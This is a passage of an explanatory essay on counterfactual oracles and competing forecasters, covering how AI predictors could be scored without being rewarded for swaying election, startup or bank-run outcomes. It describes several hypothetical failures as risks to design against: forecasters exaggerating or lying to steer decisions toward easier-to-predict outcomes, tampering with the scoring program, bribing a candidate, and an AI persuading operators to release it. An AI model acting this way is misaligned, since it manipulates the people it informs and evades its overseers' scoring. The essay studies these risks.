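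The draw has to come after the answer. Otherwise, the system could answer dishonestly whenever it didn't expect to be scored. The program also needs a clear outcome to check the answer against. An official vote count is ideal, but a question like "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the idea in machine-learning terms and lists remaining problems. Training might produce a system that optimizes its scores on later questions as well as the current one. Such a system could use an unscored answer in June to make a scored question in November easier. One commenter objects that the scoring program is part of the physical world, so a capable system might tamper with it. The poster replies that a simple comparison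 with a stored answer seems much harder to exploit than a score people assign after reading the answer.

### What the hidden answers cost

If the developer hides 1% of answers, 1,000 questions yield about 10 scored answers, though the number will usually vary by chance between 4 and 16. Getting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions.

That may be workable for daily share prices, but elections are much rarer. At the same rate, the 470 congressional races of 2026 would have given about five scored forecasts, with the next batch two years away. Five results are hardly enough to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Hiding 20% would have given about 94, but voters in those races would have had no forecast.

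*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the system works out its answer in an imagined world where nobody will read it. The developer doesn't hide any real answers, so none are lost, but it then has no real hidden cases for checking whether the imagined world is accurate.

### Shown answers still affect their readers

The proposal removes the forecaster's reason to influence events, but people can still react to the forecasts they read. In the first section's election, a counterfactual oracle would publish 52%, the expected result if nobody saw a forecast, and publishing it would still move the vote by 0.2 points.

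Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the same limit in an experiment with 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 when people saw a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The system's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on shown ones, where every company with a profit beat its forecast by 30%.

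For some questions this error is desirable. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want the prediction to be self-defeating. A warning about what will happen if nobody acts is useful because it may prompt somebody to act.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer about a world without readers describes the wrong world as soon as someone reads it. Heitzig also thinks people consult forecasters because forecasts have influence, and wants to remove only the forecaster's freedom to choose among forecasts that would come true. In the paper's example, a founder asks about her startup's chances, and investors will see the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all come true. If the forecaster gives no information, the chance is 40%, but publishing 40% lowers it to about 31%.

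Heitzig proposes publishing a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. If the set must be a single range, the rule gives 10% to 40% here, from the chance without a forecast to the level where repeated corrections would settle. A version that includes every forecast that comes true gives 10% to 90%, which favors none of them but is too wide to help the founder much. In the first section's election, the range is only 52% to 52.2%. Whether a forecast accounts for its readers' reactions therefore matters much less for a typical election than for a startup or a bank run.

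*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes another approach, which needs no hidden answers. Developers would train a predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people read its answers. Those outcomes could be added to a later model's training data, but only as facts to explain. The predictor can estimate what would happen if a given forecast were published. If several forecasts would each come true if published, separate software chooses between them using written rules that outsiders can audit.

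For the bank, such a rule could sensibly prefer a forecast of 10% to one of 90%, because a bank run does harm. In an election, preferring one forecast because of its consequences could amount to preferring a candidate. The safety proof also depends on assumptions about training. It covers a single predictor, not several answering the public at once, and leaves out people who misuse an honest one.

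### Hiding an answer from a whole electorate

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot who will win an election, and the developer scores it only on the 1% of answers that it hides. The 10,000 hidden answers all concern the same result, and the forecasts that the other 990,000 people read may have affected it. A forecaster that considered all its answers together could therefore still improve its score by exaggerating, which hiding answers was supposed to prevent.

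The developer therefore has to hide the forecast for a whole race from every user until the votes are in. Its own staff can't look either, since they might tell a campaign or trade on what they saw. A voter who asks for the forecast sees only a refusal and may look elsewhere.

Using the first section's numbers, suppose 60% of users who are refused an answer find a market price of 58% on Polymarket and read it as a vote share. The candidate then finishes on about 52.5%, so the hidden forecast that scores best is 52.5% rather than 52%. If the developer later publishes that forecast in an identical race, the candidate gets about 52.2%. The forecaster still has no reason to manipulate anyone, since its hidden answer cannot move the market price, but it has learned to predict voters who get their forecasts from a different source.

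The problem is worse if the substitute is another forecaster of the same kind. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle, because the first may predict what will happen once people read the second's answer. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe two companies whose oracles each forecast as if only their own answer were hidden, so each predicts what will happen once people read the other's.

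In the bank example, one oracle might start from 20%. The other calculates that publishing 20% would lead to a 15.8% chance, so it predicts 15.8%. The first then moves to about 13%, and they continue towards 10%. If they had started from 65%, they would have moved towards 90%. The two systems together reach a self-fulfilling forecast even though each company has followed the rules.

A commenter on the forum post implies a remedy, which is for the companies to use the same random draw so that they all hide the same questions. But pollsters and betting markets would have to join them to leave voters with no forecast. For the chosen races, that would amount to a poll ban much broader than France's, lasting the whole campaign.

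Rubi and Johannes also expect users to rephrase questions until they get an answer. Other answers can imply a hidden forecast, for example if the chatbot withholds its prediction for the Texas Senate race but predicts which party will control the Senate.

One proposal is to give users a simple substitute instead of no answer. For elections, a developer could show every user the same polling average whenever a race falls into the hidden group. The system would then learn to predict how people vote after seeing that average, rather than how they vote without any forecast. Users would have less reason to leave, and the developer would know what many of them had read.

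### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's proposal removes the incentive without hiding any answers. It applies when a decision-maker asks what would happen under each of several actions and then picks one. Suppose a campaign has a 50% chance of winning with its first plan and a 20% chance with its second. A forecaster scored on squared error expects an error of 0.25 if the campaign picks the first plan but only 0.16 if it picks the second, because a likely loss is easier to predict than an even contest. The forecaster can therefore gain by claiming that the first plan has only a 10% chance. The campaign then picks the second plan, so nobody finds out that the claim about the first was false.

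Hudson would ask two forecasters and score each on how much better it does than the other. If both are honest, they tie whichever plan the campaign picks, so neither gains from steering the campaign towards the plan that is easier to predict. For each plan, the campaign believes the more hopeful forecast. If one forecaster lies about the first plan, the campaign follows the honest one and still picks that plan. The liar's average error is then 0.41 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar loses.

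In Hudson's experiments, with eight actions and eight outcomes, a forecaster trained on its own score became more accurate about the actions people took but less accurate about all eight overall. Its users also got worse results. Competition between forecasters prevented this, and it reduced manipulation in forecasters that had already learned to manipulate.

The proof requires both forecasters to know the same things. If one knows nothing and always says 50%, its average error is 0.25 under either plan. The better-informed forecaster ties under the first plan but wins by 0.09 under the second, so it again has a reason to steer. In a fuller account, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson suggests using two copies of one model, though this works only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed.

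A reader of that account asked whether a forecaster could bribe a candidate to drop out after everyone else had predicted he would win. Hudson agreed that competition wouldn't prevent this, but replied that by default a predictive model can only make predictions. This is a good answer for a chatbot that only writes text, but a weaker one for AI agents that can also trade, send messages or spend money.

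Hudson's theorem doesn't cover public election forecasts, because an electorate doesn't choose one action from a list after comparing forecasts. The scoring idea may still help. Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is 36% plus 0.4 times the published chance, so that only a forecast of 60% matches the true chance. A single forecaster gets the lowest expected squared error by publishing 80%, which raises the true chance to 68%. Now suppose two forecasters compete and the public sees only their average. If one forecasts 60% and the other 80%, the average is 70% and the true chance is 64%, so the forecaster who exaggerated loses. But the winning forecast still influences voters, and this calculation assumes that both forecasters know how voters react.

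### From a few operators to the public

Armstrong and O'Rourke were mainly concerned with an AI that might talk its operators into releasing it. In that case, only a few known people must avoid reading a hidden answer. Unlike the public, they can agree not to look, not to ask a second system and not to act until the answer has been scored. Hudson's decision-maker similarly controls which action follows from the forecasts.

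Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, which limits the system to a short list of approved answers, is even less suitable for the public. The limit leaves little room for a message that manipulates an operator, but even an answer as short as "candidate A will win" could affect voters. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against using this design for questions where naming an outcome can make it likely.

The rule against rewarding a forecaster for events it may have influenced is easier to keep. Without hiding anything, a company could score its system only on events that few of its users asked about. If one voter in 10,000 saw the forecast in the first section's election, publishing it would move the vote by about 0.00004 points. But skill at predicting obscure races may not carry over to famous ones.

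A company that refuses all election forecasts could score its system on all 470 congressional races, instead of the about five that a 1% hiding rate would provide. The system could write a forecast for each race, and the company could keep the forecasts sealed until the votes were counted. Users who asked for a forecast would still get an ordinary refusal.
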